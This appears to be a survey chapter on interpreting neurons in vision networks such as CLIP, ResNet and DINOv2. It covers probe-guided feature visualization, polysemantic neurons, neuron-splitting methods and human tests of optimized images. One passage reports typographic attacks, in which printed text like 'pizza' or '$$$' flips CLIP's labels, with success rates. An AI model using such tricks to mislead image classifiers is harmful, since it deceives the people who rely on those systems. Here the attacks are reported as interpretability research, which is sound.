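With random sampling, a researcher who suspects that a neuron has a particular facet can only sample more images and hope the facet appears. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) instead choose the facet first, such as faces or written text, and then search for an image of that kind. They developed this method for CLIP, a network in which some neurons respond to photographs, drawings and written words.

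### The Spider-Man neuron

CLIP learned from captions instead of a fixed list of categories. Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). One of its two networks turns an image into a vector, or list of numbers, and the other does the same for a text. Each training step takes N pairs (32,768 in practice) and compares every image with every text by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. It then adjusts both networks to raise the cosine for the N matching pairs and lower it for the N² − N mismatched ones.

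Goh and colleagues studied CLIP's image network, mainly in RN50x4, a ResNet-50 scaled up to use about four times as much computation. They treat each channel of its last convolutional layer as one neuron. Channel 244, the Spider-Man neuron, responds to photographs of spiders and the hero in costume, comics, spider-themed icons, and images of the word "spider". The word reaches the network as pixels, so the response doesn't depend on CLIP's text network. For comparison, they show a person detector from GoogLeNet, which responds to photographed faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

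CLIP's training plausibly explains these neurons. A caption about Spider-Man can accompany a film still, a comic or a picture of the film's title, so CLIP has to match all three with similar texts. ImageNet's labels create much less need for a neuron that responds to all three.

The Spider-Man neuron is multifaceted but not polysemantic, because its facets share a theme. In a sample of 50 neurons from this layer, Goh and colleagues judged 76% to be interpretable and 18% to be polysemantic with interpretable facets, and couldn't interpret the other 6%. One polysemantic neuron responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. These have little in common except their spelling, which suggests that the text facet can join unrelated meanings.

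Goh and colleagues compare CLIP's neurons to the Halle Berry cell, though they think of the neurons more as visual versions of topics. In the course notes *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024), Feucht finds the comparison a little odd. CLIP has to connect images with high-level meanings to do well in training, so the only surprise is that a single neuron can carry such a meaning. She adds that one author of the 2005 brain study now doubts that line of work.

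### Adding a probe to the objective

To draw the face facet of a neuron, one first collects photographs of faces and a set of ordinary photographs. The next step is to train a linear probe on the activations of an earlier layer. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, and training sets the weights w so that the total is high for faces and low for other images. The last step is activation maximization with the probe in the objective:

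x* = argmax [f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))]

Here g turns the image x into the activations of the earlier layer, and f turns those into the activation of the chosen neuron, so the first term is the usual objective. In the second term, the gradient ∇f(g(x)) has one number for each activation in the earlier layer instead of one for each pixel value. ⊙ multiplies the earlier activations by this gradient entry by entry, so each product estimates how much one earlier activation contributes to the neuron. Finally, wᵀ multiplies each contribution by the corresponding probe weight and adds up the results.

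Goh and colleagues found that the images were much worse when they used a simpler objective, f(g(x)) + wᵀg(x), which applies the probe to the activations themselves. They believe the gradient helps by reducing the influence of activations that do not contribute to the neuron.

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose the earlier layer has only four channels and the neuron is a weighted sum of them, so its gradient is constant. The last two columns show how much each objective rises when a channel's activation rises by 1.

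| Channel | Face probe's weight | Neuron's gradient | Simpler objective | Actual objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bare skin | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Letters | −1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Webbing | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With the simpler objective, the search adds bare skin, which the neuron ignores, and letters still raise the score somewhat. With the actual objective, only eyes and webbing raise the score, and together they would make a masked face.

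For a neuron of this kind, the whole objective reduces to a sum of contributions, each multiplied by 1 + w:

Σᵢ (1 + wᵢ) · gᵢ · ∂f/∂gᵢ

A feature with zero gradient adds nothing to the objective whatever its weight, but a feature that barely affects the neuron can still add a lot if its weight is large. If the gradient for bare skin were 0.1 and the probe's weight for it 40, skin would add 4.1 per unit, more than webbing does. When a weight is below −1, 1 + w is negative, so a feature that lowers the neuron's activation raises the objective. If foliage has a weight of −2 and lowers the activation by 1 per unit, it raises the objective by 1 per unit, so the search adds foliage to an image that should show a face that activates the neuron. In a real network the gradient changes with the image, so the sum describes only small changes, but the size of the probe's weights clearly matters.

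Goh built the method on Olah's diversity term. The article reports that the same substitution, replacing g(x) with g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)), also greatly improves that term. Features the neuron ignores, such as the extra curves in the fur example, then no longer make two images count as different.

### Which facets the images can show

Goh and colleagues took their examples for the architecture, indoor and nature facets from SUN397, a collection of scene photographs. For faces they combined the FairFace and Flickr-Faces-HQ datasets, and for pose they used the bounding boxes around objects in the VOC2012 photographs. They also had facets for text and logos. OpenAI labels the images in its announcement of the work "Any", "Text", "Face", "Logo", "Architecture", "Indoor" and "Nature", where "Any" is presumably the ordinary image without a probe.

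The main advantage over clustering is that the same probe can be used for every neuron. In the method of Nguyen and colleagues, the third cluster for "bell pepper" doesn't correspond to any cluster for "movie theater". With a face probe, a researcher can compare the face images of many neurons side by side. For CLIP's emotion neurons, these images show smiling, crying and wide-eyed shock, and the differences between the neurons are easy to see because every image is a face. The probe's photographs also don't have to activate the neuron, so a facet can appear even if it is missing from the photographs that activate the neuron most.

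The drawback is that someone has to think of the facet in advance. None of the named facets is for drawings, although the Spider-Man neuron is remarkable partly because it responds to them. There is also no facet for maps, although Goh and colleagues found neurons for regions of the world that respond to the corresponding part of an unlabelled world map. None of the seven probes would be a natural way to discover this.

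Naming the kind of image doesn't determine its content, however. One of the first images optimized for a South Africa neuron contained "Imbewu", a word the researchers had to look up. It is the name of a South African television drama. A text probe could bring out similarly unexpected words for other neurons.

A more serious problem is that the search returns an image for every facet, whether or not the neuron has it. An architecture probe will produce an image for the Spider-Man neuron, perhaps of a building with web-like windows. As with other optimized images, only the neuron's own activation, f(g(x)) without the probe's term in the objective, could show whether architecture is one of the neuron's facets.

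### Evidence from photographs and written words

The evidence for the facets is better than the evidence for the images drawn with probes. Petrov and Goh first noticed the Spider-Man neuron by looking at the dataset images that activate each neuron most, so they knew it responded to several kinds of image before anyone drew it with a probe. For several other neurons, the team collected images across the whole range of activations and sorted them by hand. They studied the Donald Trump neuron most thoroughly, with about 650 images. More than 90% of the images that activated it by over 30 standard deviations were related to him, while people he had worked closely with, such as Mike Pence, activated it less.

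A neuron for East Africa shows why a weaker facet may need a probe. The team sorted more than 400 images for it without seeing the activations. The strongest activations came mostly from flags, country names and other national symbols, but moderate activations were much more common and came mostly from images related to ethnicity. Ordinary activation maximization favours the strongest response, so it would probably draw flags or words. A face probe could reveal the response to people, but its image wouldn't show that faces excite the neuron less than flags do.

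The text facets also affect how CLIP classifies images. Goh and colleagues printed the same text eight times over a photograph and measured how often a classifier built on RN50x4 changed its answer to their target class. The classifier labeled a photograph of a chihuahua as a pizza with 83.7% confidence when "pizza" was printed over it. Across 1,000 ImageNet validation photographs, "trash" changed the answer to "waste container" 95.4% of the time, "shark" changed it to "great white shark" 62.2% of the time, and "$$$" changed it to "piggy bank" 36.4% of the time. The text covered about 7% to 8% of the pixels.

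The team found the "trash" and "$$$" attacks by looking for neurons that respond both to the object and to related text. The neurons' facets therefore led to a correct prediction about the whole network, which is stronger support than a recognizable picture. However, the tests don't prove that each change went through one particular neuron.

Photographs can also mislead if they come from a collection that doesn't match the network's training images. *CoE* (2025) found the units of a CLIP ResNet-50 more polysemantic than those of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The paper suggests this may be partly because it measured both networks with ImageNet photographs, while CLIP learned from a much wider range of images. It also suggests that CLIP may have more polysemantic units because it has more concepts to represent.

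### The largest models

Goh and colleagues found multimodal neurons in CLIP models of every size they examined, but they had difficulty making feature visualization work on the largest ones and could not explain why. This matters for the facet method, which adds a probe term to ordinary activation maximization. If activation maximization can't produce a clear image on its own, a clear image produced with the probe may reflect the probe more than the neuron.

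Some versions of CLIP use vision transformers. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) presents optimized images for one of these, including for a neuron in layer 10 that relates to morbidity. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reported that there was still no generally accepted method for making such images for vision transformers, and did not use a published one because a step in it seemed hard to justify.

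### Tracing the facets through the network

In *clip enrichment circuits*, Hough, Liu and Ryan looked for where the facets originate in a smaller model, CLIP-RN50. Each channel of its last layer adds two inputs, one from a convolution and one carried over from an earlier layer. One channel responds to the word "you" and to bloody wounds. The response to wounds comes mainly from the convolution and the response to the word mainly from the earlier layer, so here the network itself keeps the two facets separate until the final addition.

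This seems to be unusual. For about 86% of channels, the earlier layer supplied over 90% of the input when the network processed the channel's own optimized image. Hough, Liu and Ryan are unsure how accurate this measure is, and the "you" channel is one reason for doubt. The earlier layer supplied 99.66% of that channel's input, but the optimized images mostly showed the word. An image of a wound might have given a very different figure. Measuring the shares on a separate image for each facet would avoid this problem, and a probe could supply the images.

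Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, follow the neurons in the other direction, towards CLIP's output, without naming any facets first. After the last convolutional layer, CLIP's ResNets combine the positions of the image through attention heads. Each head gives every position a weight, so one head may pick up a neuron's activation where another mostly ignores it. The contribution of neuron n through head h is

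r(n, h) = [Σᵢ aᵢ(h) · zᵢ(n)] · W(n, h)

where zᵢ(n) is the neuron's activation at position i, aᵢ(h) is the head's weight for that position, and W(n, h) is a fixed list of numbers. Neuron 624 of the RN50x16 model responds to butterflies in general, but the images with the largest contributions through head 21 show clothing with butterflies on it.

Bu and Gandelsman replaced each pair's contribution with a single direction in CLIP's output, and ImageNet accuracy stayed at 70.7%. When they used a single direction for each whole neuron, accuracy fell to 66.9%. The first result follows almost directly from the formula, because the image affects only the number in the brackets and W(n, h) stays the same. It therefore doesn't show that a pair has only one facet. Two unrelated kinds of image can both make that number large, and Bu and Gandelsman report that pairs remain polysemantic, though many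 are less so than neurons.

They found such narrower concepts in all six neurons they inspected, which they drew at random from 30 that matched an English word well. ChatGPT compared the top images and suggested which pairs to look at. The automatic text description missed the clothing because the pair's direction was much closer to "butterfly" than to "butterfly clothing". So the method can separate a facet that nobody named in advance, but someone still has to look at the images to recognize it.

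### Letting the search find the words

Other recent work also describes CLIP's contents in words. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* traces each neuron's effect through later attention heads to the output and describes that effect with a small set of texts. Each neuron's effect is significant for fewer than 2% of images. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) changes CLIP's training to make its features easier to interpret, then names each feature after the words that activate it most, from a list of 98,619. The top images for its "dog" and "cat" features include photographs, logos and written words, much like those of the Spider-Man neuron. A name such as "dog" identifies what these facets share but doesn't show that they include written words.

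*DEXTER* (2025), which applies to classifiers in general, searches for a text prompt that makes the image generator Stable Diffusion produce a picture that strongly activates the chosen neurons. With a facet probe, the researcher chooses what the image should show, such as a face. *DEXTER* makes that choice through its search, so it could find a facet missing from the researcher's list. However, its activation objective doesn't reward finding a second facet once the first prompt works.

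## Hidden neurons that respond to unrelated things, and how they are split

Neuron 22 of layer six in the 2016 study responds to photographs of turtles and other sea creatures, divers, bells, faces and trucks. Nguyen and colleagues got an image like a turtle wearing goggles for this neuron, even when they started from average photographs of human faces or of cars. Before looking for a separate image of each facet, one would want to know whether the neuron has several facets.

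### Explanations for the turtle with goggles

One possible explanation is that some clusters mixed different subjects. Nguyen and colleagues divided the neuron's 1,000 photographs into ten clusters, so turtles and divers may have been averaged together, and more clusters might have separated them. This could explain a hybrid image that started from a mixed average, but not one that started from an average of faces.

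The neuron may also represent "something underwater", as Nguyen and colleagues described it. That fits the sea creatures and divers among its top 15 photographs, but not the bells and trucks in the wider set of 1,000. The bells and trucks would be weaker evidence against this description if they excite the neuron only slightly.

A third possibility is that all these photographs share a shape. A diver's mask, a bell, a head and a car wheel all have a curved outline, vaguely like goggles. The neuron would then have a single facet, which would explain why every search ended at the same picture.

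Finally, the neuron may be part of a distributed code, in which a layer represents each concept by a pattern across many neurons. In a binary code for the alphabet, the third digit is 1 for a set of letters that have nothing else in common. The photographs that activate one neuron could be an equally arbitrary set, in which case no description of that neuron alone would make sense.

To decide between these explanations, Nguyen and colleagues made heatmaps, which mark the pixels of a photograph that contributed most to the neuron's activation. They tried deconvolution, but the results were too noisy to read. They also tried layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the activation among the neurons of the layer below according to how much each contributed, then repeats this layer by layer down to the pixels. These heatmaps highlighted the outlines of divers, sharks and turtles, but also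 of a metal bell, human heads and car wheels.

That seems to support the shared-shape explanation, but a neuron that recognized each of these objects separately could also rely on their outlines. A heatmap shows where in the photograph the activation came from, but not what the neuron detects there. A more direct test would be to show the network a bare ring on a grey background. If the ring activated the neuron about as strongly as a turtle does, the shape alone would be enough to produce the response.

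Nguyen and colleagues concluded that it was unclear what the neuron detects. They concluded the same about many other neurons in layers six and seven, though not all of these produced hybrid images. From every starting image, one neuron in layer seven produced an arch and another produced a quail-like bird.

### Replacing a neuron with directions

Later researchers tried to split such neurons into parts that are easier to interpret. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) worked with a late layer of 2,048 channels in the ImageNet classifier Inception V3. They treated each channel's average over all positions as one neuron.

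For each neuron, the method takes the 100 photographs that activate it most and compares the layer's activation vectors for them. It merges the most similar photographs, then the most similar groups, and stops when the remaining groups are further apart than a chosen threshold. The number of groups left becomes the number of clusters for k-means, which sorts the photographs again. The method then removes outliers and any cluster with fewer than five photographs. The average vector of each remaining cluster, scaled to length 1, is a concept vector v. An image x has activation v · φ(x) along the concept, where φ(x) is the layer's activation vector for x.

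Neuron 35 responds to apples and to sports scenes. Three of the 100 photographs that activate it most showed net-like patterns, but this cluster was too small to keep. Removing this cluster and the outliers left 52 photographs, so the two concept vectors describe only about half of what activates the neuron most. Other neurons respond to both peacocks and vans, or to both toilet rolls and the faces of one breed of dog.

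Neuron 1 resembles the turtle-and-diver neuron, since it responds to underwater scenes and to scuba divers. With a threshold between about 14 and 17, the method finds two clusters, one of divers and one of general underwater scenes such as coral. Above 17, it finds one cluster. Because the user chooses the threshold, the method can't determine whether "something underwater" is one concept or two. O'Mahony and colleagues suggest that it may help to think of concepts as varying continuously within a layer.

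They also showed photographs with high activations along the concept vectors to eight people, three of them experts. In four questions, participants had to find the image that belonged to a different concept, and all eight succeeded every time. Participants also agreed with suggested labels 97% of the time. This is good evidence that each group of photographs has a common theme, though the study was very small.

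It is less clear that the concept vectors are parts of the neuron. The "apple" vector averages each of the layer's 2,048 activations over apple photographs, including those of neurons that respond to leaves or tabletops. Starting from another neuron that responds to apples could give almost the same vector. The vector describes how the whole layer represents apples, and neuron 35 is only a small part of that representation.

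### Clustering what the previous layer contributes

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, cluster something more specific to the neuron. For each photograph, they estimate how much every neuron i in the previous layer contributes to the activation of the chosen neuron k:

Rᵢ = Aᵢ · ∂Aₖ/∂Aᵢ

Goh and colleagues used this product in their facet objective, where Aᵢ and Aₖ are the two neurons' activations. If the chosen neuron only sums its weighted inputs, the derivative is neuron i's weight, and Rᵢ is exactly what neuron i adds to the sum.

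One neuron in ResNet-101 responds to vegetation on the horizon, but some of the photographs that excite it also contain boats or aeroplanes. These objects change the activations of the neuron's own layer, so clustering those activations can separate photographs that excite the neuron for the same reason. The contributions vary less across these photographs because they mainly reflect what the neuron uses.

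Dreyer and colleagues applied the method to the second-to-last layer of three ResNets. For each neuron, they took the 100 ImageNet photographs that activate it most, computed each photograph's list of contributions, and divided the lists into two clusters by k-means. They call each cluster a virtual neuron, though the network itself doesn't change. They assign a new photograph to a virtual neuron by computing its contributions and picking the nearest cluster centre.

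In ResNet-50, this separated lipsticks from boars for one neuron and printed letters from orcas for another. Two clusters were too few for neurons that seem to respond to three kinds of image.

To score the results, Dreyer and colleagues crop each photograph to the part that matters to the neuron and pass it through CLIP's image network. This gives a vector eᵢ, called an embedding, for each crop. The distance between two crops is

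Dᵢⱼ = ‖eᵢ − eⱼ‖

Dreyer and colleagues compared the average distance between crops in different clusters with the average distance within clusters. If one cluster contains lipsticks and the other boars, the average between clusters should be much larger. Clusters based on contributions did better on this measure than clusters based on the layer's activations. They came close to the clusters that Dreyer and colleagues treated as the ideal, which were based on the embeddings of DINOv2, a vision network trained without labels. The ranking was the same for two to five clusters.

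They also used the score to look for polysemantic neurons, this time clustering the CLIP embeddings with k-means. Clustering reduced the distances for most of the 2,048 neurons in ResNet-50, with larger reductions for a few hundred. Because k-means groups nearby embeddings, it should reduce the distances somewhat even for a neuron with one facet. Only the larger reductions suggest that a neuron is polysemantic.

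### Splitting the weights

A virtual neuron is a label for a group of photographs. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) instead added new channels to the network. They looked for channels in ResNet-50 that matter for two ImageNet classes and averaged the contributions over the photographs of each class. They counted a channel as polysemantic if the cosine between the two averages was below 0.5. Channel 1660, which responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers, had a cosine of 0.47.

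They replaced each such channel with two copies and removed from each copy the connections that mainly serve the other class. Connections that serve neither class in particular remain in both copies and would be counted twice, so they added a third channel that subtracts them once. The new channels had average activations of 114% and 125% of the original for their own class, and −9% and −21% for the other.

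*DUNE* splits a neuron into subunits without class labels or a third channel. It takes the image patches that excite the neuron most. For each patch, it multiplies each input by its weight to get a vector of contributions, then scales that vector to length 1. It clusters these vectors, treats each cluster as a subunit, and averages the vectors in each cluster into a profile r.

The next step is to divide the neuron's weights among the subunits. With two subunits, the first receives the whole weight of input j if

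ρ · |rⱼ⁽¹⁾| > |rⱼ⁽²⁾|

where ρ is a margin between 0 and 1. The second receives it if the reverse holds, with the two profiles exchanged. If neither profile is larger by a sufficient margin, each subunit gets half the weight. With more than two subunits, several can win an input together and share its weight equally.

Suppose a neuron responds to lipsticks and boars and has three inputs, for gloss, bristles and rounded outlines, with weights of 2, 3 and 1. A typical lipstick photograph activates the inputs at 3, 0 and 2, so they contribute 6, 0 and 2. A typical boar photograph activates them at 0.5, 2 and 2, so they contribute 1, 6 and 2. Scaling each list of contributions to length 1 gives the profiles in the table, which uses ρ = 0.5.

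| Input | Original weight | Lipstick profile | Boar profile | Weight in lipstick subunit | Weight in boar subunit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloss | 2 | 0.95 | 0.16 | 2 | 0 |
| Bristles | 3 | 0 | 0.94 | 0 | 3 |
| Rounded outline | 1 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For the lipstick photograph, the lipstick subunit outputs 7 and the boar subunit outputs 1, which add up to the original neuron's 8. For the boar photograph, they output 2 and 7, which add up to the original neuron's 9. The sums match for every image because the weights in each row add up to the original weight. *DUNE* also splits the neuron's bias, a constant added to its input, into parts that add up to the original bias.

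A higher ρ makes it easier for one subunit to take the whole weight for an input. With ρ = 1, the lipstick subunit would take the whole weight for rounded outlines because 0.32 is greater than 0.31, and its output for the boar would rise from 2 to 3. *DUNE* tries 20 values of ρ for each neuron and keeps the one that separates the clusters best. When *DUNE* fixed ρ at 1 for all neurons in a test on DINOv2, a measure of the similarity among each subunit's photographs fell to 50, compared with 62 to 65 for every lower value.

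### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, unlike the subunits, reproduce a layer's activations only approximately. *DUNE* compares the two approaches on the last layer of DINOv2, which has 768 neurons. The table below lists these original neurons alongside the methods, which produced about eight times as many units.

The C-Score is the similarity measure from the test of ρ. It is the average cosine similarity between the original layer's activation vectors for the 100 images that excite a unit most, with more weight given to images that excite the unit strongly. SIM@1 measures how well a single concept described in words predicts the unit's activation on new images. The last two columns show how well the network classifies ImageNet images after the replacement and how closely the replacement matches the layer's original activations.

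| Units | C-Score | SIM@1 | Accuracy | Match (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% | 100% |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 22.6 | 8.1 | 84.3% | 99.97% |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 51.6 | 33.0 | 81.3% | 84.8% |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| *DUNE* | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% | 100% |

The perfect match follows from the way *DUNE* divides the weights, so only the first two columns measure whether the subunits make sense. On those, the subunits score far better than the original neurons. Splitting the weights at random into the same number of parts gave a C-Score of 35.7 and a SIM@1 of 13.4, so the improvement doesn't come merely from having more units.

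*DUNE* outperforms the autoencoders less consistently. On a larger version of DINOv2, its SIM@1 was 30.2, compared with 37.2 for the Archetypal autoencoder. On the convolutional network ConvNeXtV2, *DUNE* scored 18.5, barely more than the original neurons' 18.2, while the best autoencoder scored 33.0. In a language model, where a judge had to spot the passage that didn't belong, the subunits scored 20.8, the original neurons 20.3 and the best autoencoder 29.1.

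The number of subunits is also an imperfect measure of the number of facets. The clustering procedure finds the number of subunits for each neuron, but the result depends on the minimum cluster size and on how many patches are clustered. *DUNE* adjusted these settings to match the size of the autoencoders. In a run with about four subunits per neuron on average, clustering split 673 of the 768 neurons. This doesn't show that all 673 are polysemantic, because some of the clusters could be denser regions of a continuous range.

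The main comparison used each neuron's top 400,000 patches out of about 2.6 million. This is a much broader sample than the 100 photographs in *PURE* and should include facets that excite the neuron only moderately. But the default minimum cluster size is 1,000 patches, so a rare facet would not get its own subunit.

### Do different facets use different inputs?

*PURE*, *DUNE* and the method of Hesse and colleagues all assume that different facets excite a neuron through different neurons in the previous layer. This seems reasonable, because if two photographs produce identical contributions, nothing in the neuron's input distinguishes them.

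The assumption can still fail when neurons in the previous layer are polysemantic. If one of those neurons responded to both gloss and bristles, lipsticks and boars would have similar profiles. Clustering would probably find one group, so the neuron being studied wouldn't be split. This procedure can't undo mixing that happened a layer earlier.

The opposite error is to split one facet because its photographs use somewhat different inputs. Dreyer and colleagues found neurons with many top photographs from one class, such as lacewings (a kind of insect). The photographs from that class had such similar contributions that they formed their own cluster, even though CLIP grouped the photographs differently.

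The results of Hesse and colleagues are weak evidence for the assumption, because they only split channels for which the two classes already used different inputs. *DUNE* provides better evidence, since its subunits became more coherent when neurons were split by contributions but not when they were split at random. Dreyer and colleagues also compared pairs of photographs across all neurons in the layer and found that differences in contributions correlated more strongly with CLIP distances than differences in activations did.

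The same analysis could help explain the turtle-and-diver neuron. If turtles, bells and wheels excite it through the same neurons in layer five, it becomes more plausible that the neuron responds to an outline they share. If each excites it through a separate group, the neuron is more likely to combine unrelated features.

### Relying on another network's idea of similarity

Most of this evidence relies on a network's measure of image similarity, which can fail to match what a neuron detects. Neuron 271 in ResNet-50 seems to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in toy windmills and in dogs' ears. CLIP separates the windmills from the dogs, so a method that splits the neuron would get a better score than one that correctly leaves it whole. Dreyer and colleagues describe this as a disadvantage of using CLIP and ask whether the aim should be to separate what looks different or what the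 network under study represents differently.

This problem would be particularly serious for the turtle-and-diver neuron. CLIP's training captions mention turtles and bells much more often than curved outlines, so CLIP would probably make the neuron appear to respond to unrelated things even if it detects only the outline.

The C-Score avoids a second network by using the original layer's activations, but it favours methods that work with the same activations. *DUNE* tests an alternative that clusters these activations and uses the cluster centres as directions, much as O'Mahony and colleagues do. This alternative scored higher than *DUNE* on the C-Score (80 against 65) but lower on SIM@1 (26 against 34). Its higher C-Score therefore doesn't mean that its units are easier to describe.

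*DUNE* also includes a test that doesn't depend on how similar a subunit's images are. It uses LLaVA-OneVision, a model that captions images. The authors asked the model, for instance, whether an image contained a cake, and identified the subunits that supported the answer "yes". They then switched these subunits off and had the model write a new caption. The object disappeared from 69% of captions, while 56% of the other objects remained. Multiplying the two shares gives 0.39, compared with a best result of 0.32 with a sparse autoencoder and 0.23 with whole neurons.

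This test shows that the subunits affect the output in a fairly specific way, but not that each subunit has a single facet, because it switched off whole groups of subunits at once. Almost half of the other objects also disappeared, so even these groups were not specific to one object.

### Optimized images of the parts

*DUNE* illustrates subunits only with photographs, and *PURE* also relies on cropped photographs. O'Mahony and colleagues, by contrast, optimized images for neuron 35 and its two concept vectors. The neuron's image was not interpretable, but the apple vector produced round shapes with the hollow around an apple's stem, and the sports vector produced large green squares like playing fields.

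Hesse and colleagues used MACO to visualize channel 1660. The original channel's image contained both cauliflower patterns and parts of digital clocks. After the split, the two were easier to tell apart, but the clock channel's image still contained faint cauliflower patterns. They suggest this is because the new channels still share many connections. In the invented example, the shared weight for rounded outlines could have a similar effect.

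Both are single examples, chosen to illustrate a method, but they suggest that optimization works better on the parts than on the whole neuron. The same optimization would be easy to apply to *DUNE*'s subunits, since each is a weighted sum with a computable gradient. One would also have to check the original neuron's activation, because subunits can have negative outputs. An image that strongly excites the lipstick subunit might push the boar subunit so far below zero that the neuron hardly responds.

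Features from sparse autoencoders, including Flovik's "golf ball" feature, have received more attention. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* compares optimized images of such features with images of ordinary channels in one layer of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. A feature can behave differently at each denoising step (time-step), so the paper makes separate images for up to three time-steps at which the feature is often among the most active.

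| Target | Content of the optimized images | Highest activation | Normal activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 25 | Fur, eyes, noses, paws and feathers | 14.3 | 3–5 |
| Channel 1214 | Butterfly shapes at one time-step, noise at two | 11.7 | 2.5–3.5 |
| Feature 9984 | Coloured strokes along a diagonal | 10.6 | At most 3–4 |
| Feature 10331 | A human figure at two of three time-steps | 6.7 | – |

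The muddled images of the channels excited their targets at least as far beyond the normal range as the clear image of feature 9984 did, so low activation can't explain the muddle. According to the paper, the search found unnatural patterns that excite several unrelated things at once.

The images from the generator's training set that most activate channel 25 all show animals, including dogs, cats and bears. By the definitions used here, the channel could therefore be a multifaceted neuron for animals rather than a polysemantic one, and its optimized image would then mix facets that share a meaning.

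The paper attributes the difference in clarity to the autoencoder, but the searches also differed in other ways. Each began with a picture that the generator made while the target was artificially strengthened, by a factor of 50 for channels and 500 for features. Only the images of channels had penalties for roughness. The authors chose the settings that looked best for each kind of target, which is fair to both.

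They tuned these settings on the first 30 channels and the first 30 features, and judged all results by eye. Three of the four main examples come from outside those 30, so we can't use them to estimate what share of features give clear images. The choice of regularizer could also change what a feature seemed to represent. Feature 14 first gave a muddy texture like a crowd, but it gave cables after they used stronger random shifts, rotations and scaling and added a penalty on unusual average values. Cables also appear in the training images that activate this feature.

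Feature 9984 is the best example of why it helps to optimize images of such features. Its optimized images showed strokes from the top left to the bottom right at every time-step. The training images that activate it turned out to share this diagonal layout, but they have no object or texture in common, so someone who saw only these images might miss the layout and call the feature polysemantic. The starting pictures did not show the diagonal clearly, so the optimization must have strengthened it.

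## Whether people can predict a neuron's response from its images

The diagonal in feature 9984's images is convincing because readers can look for it in the photographs. But they are still judging by eye, as in the 2016 comparison of regularizers, and scores based on embedding distances only replace that judgement with another network's output. A stricter test is to show people a neuron's images and have them predict its response to a new photograph. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran what they believed was the first such test for hidden layers.

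### Choosing between two photographs

Each trial concerned one channel of GoogLeNet. One side of the screen showed nine reference images that excite the channel strongly, and the other showed nine that push its activation as low as possible. Two new photographs appeared between them, one from near the top and one from the very bottom of 50,000 ImageNet photographs ranked by how strongly they activate the channel. Participants had to pick the one that excites the channel, so guessing would be right half the time. The reference images were either photographs or optimized images made by the method in *Feature Visualization*, which can minimize a channel's activation as well as maximize it.

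The first experiment had ten participants, all familiar with convolutional networks, and covered 45 channels. The second had 23 participants, 13 of them non-experts, covered 80 channels, and also varied the number of reference images. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) later repeated the comparison online with 260 people, each of whom saw only one kind of reference image.

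| Experiment | Reference images | Correct with optimized images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nine strongest, nine weakest | 82% | 92% |
| Second | One strongest | 65% | 73% |
| Second | Nine strongest, nine weakest | 72% | 91% |
| Online repeat | Nine strongest, nine weakest | 65% | 84% |

Participants in the first experiment were close to chance without any reference images, so the optimized images did help. But participants were more accurate with photographs in every comparison, by 8 to 19 points. With photographs, they also answered correctly about 3.7 seconds faster on average and were more confident. Experts did no better than other participants. In the first experiment, photographs helped more even for the nine channels that were hand-picked because their optimized images looked easy to interpret.

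Participants get some answers right by elimination. If the nine weakest images all show corn and one of the two photographs shows corn, a participant can correctly pick the other without knowing what excites the channel. Several participants told Borowski and colleagues that the weakest images had influenced their decisions.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with photographs in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They replaced the nine images that activate a neuron most strongly with nine from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the neuron. Participants were still right 60% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. Accounting for these baselines can change which network looks easier to understand. In an earlier test, people scored 83% for the ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer, but the transformer's score is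 about 26 points above its baseline, compared with 23 for the ResNet-50.

Nobody has measured the same baseline with optimized images. If the weakest photographs help participants eliminate wrong answers more than the weakest optimized images do, that would explain some of the 19-point gap. It can't explain the 8-point gap in the second experiment, where participants saw one strongly activating image and no weak ones.

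### Whether the nine images showed different facets

According to the paper's appendix, Borowski and colleagues added the diversity term from *Feature Visualization* whenever they made more than one image. The photographs therefore beat a set of nine optimized images that the search had pushed to differ. If the optimized images had been near copies, we could have learned little about facets from the result, because nine different photographs can show several facets of a channel and would have had an obvious advantage.

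Accuracy with optimized images rose from 65% with one image to 72% with nine strong and nine weak ones, but the number of images, the use of weak images and the diversity term all changed together. No participant saw nine images made without the diversity term, so these results don't show whether it helped.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* came closer to testing facets. It used the same task for 767 units in nine networks, with more than 1,900 participants. To capture polysemantic units faithfully, the study set the weight of the diversity term separately for each unit, searching for the largest weight at which the optimized images still excited the unit at least as strongly as any photograph in the dataset. Photographs still did better in every network for which the study had both kinds of image. Optimized images were more useful for a ResNet-50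 trained to resist adversarial noise than for the ordinary version, but still much less useful than photographs.

At least two problems could explain why diverse images didn't close the gap. The images may differ mainly in things the unit ignores, like the extra curves in the fur example, or they may show several facets in a form that people find hard to read.

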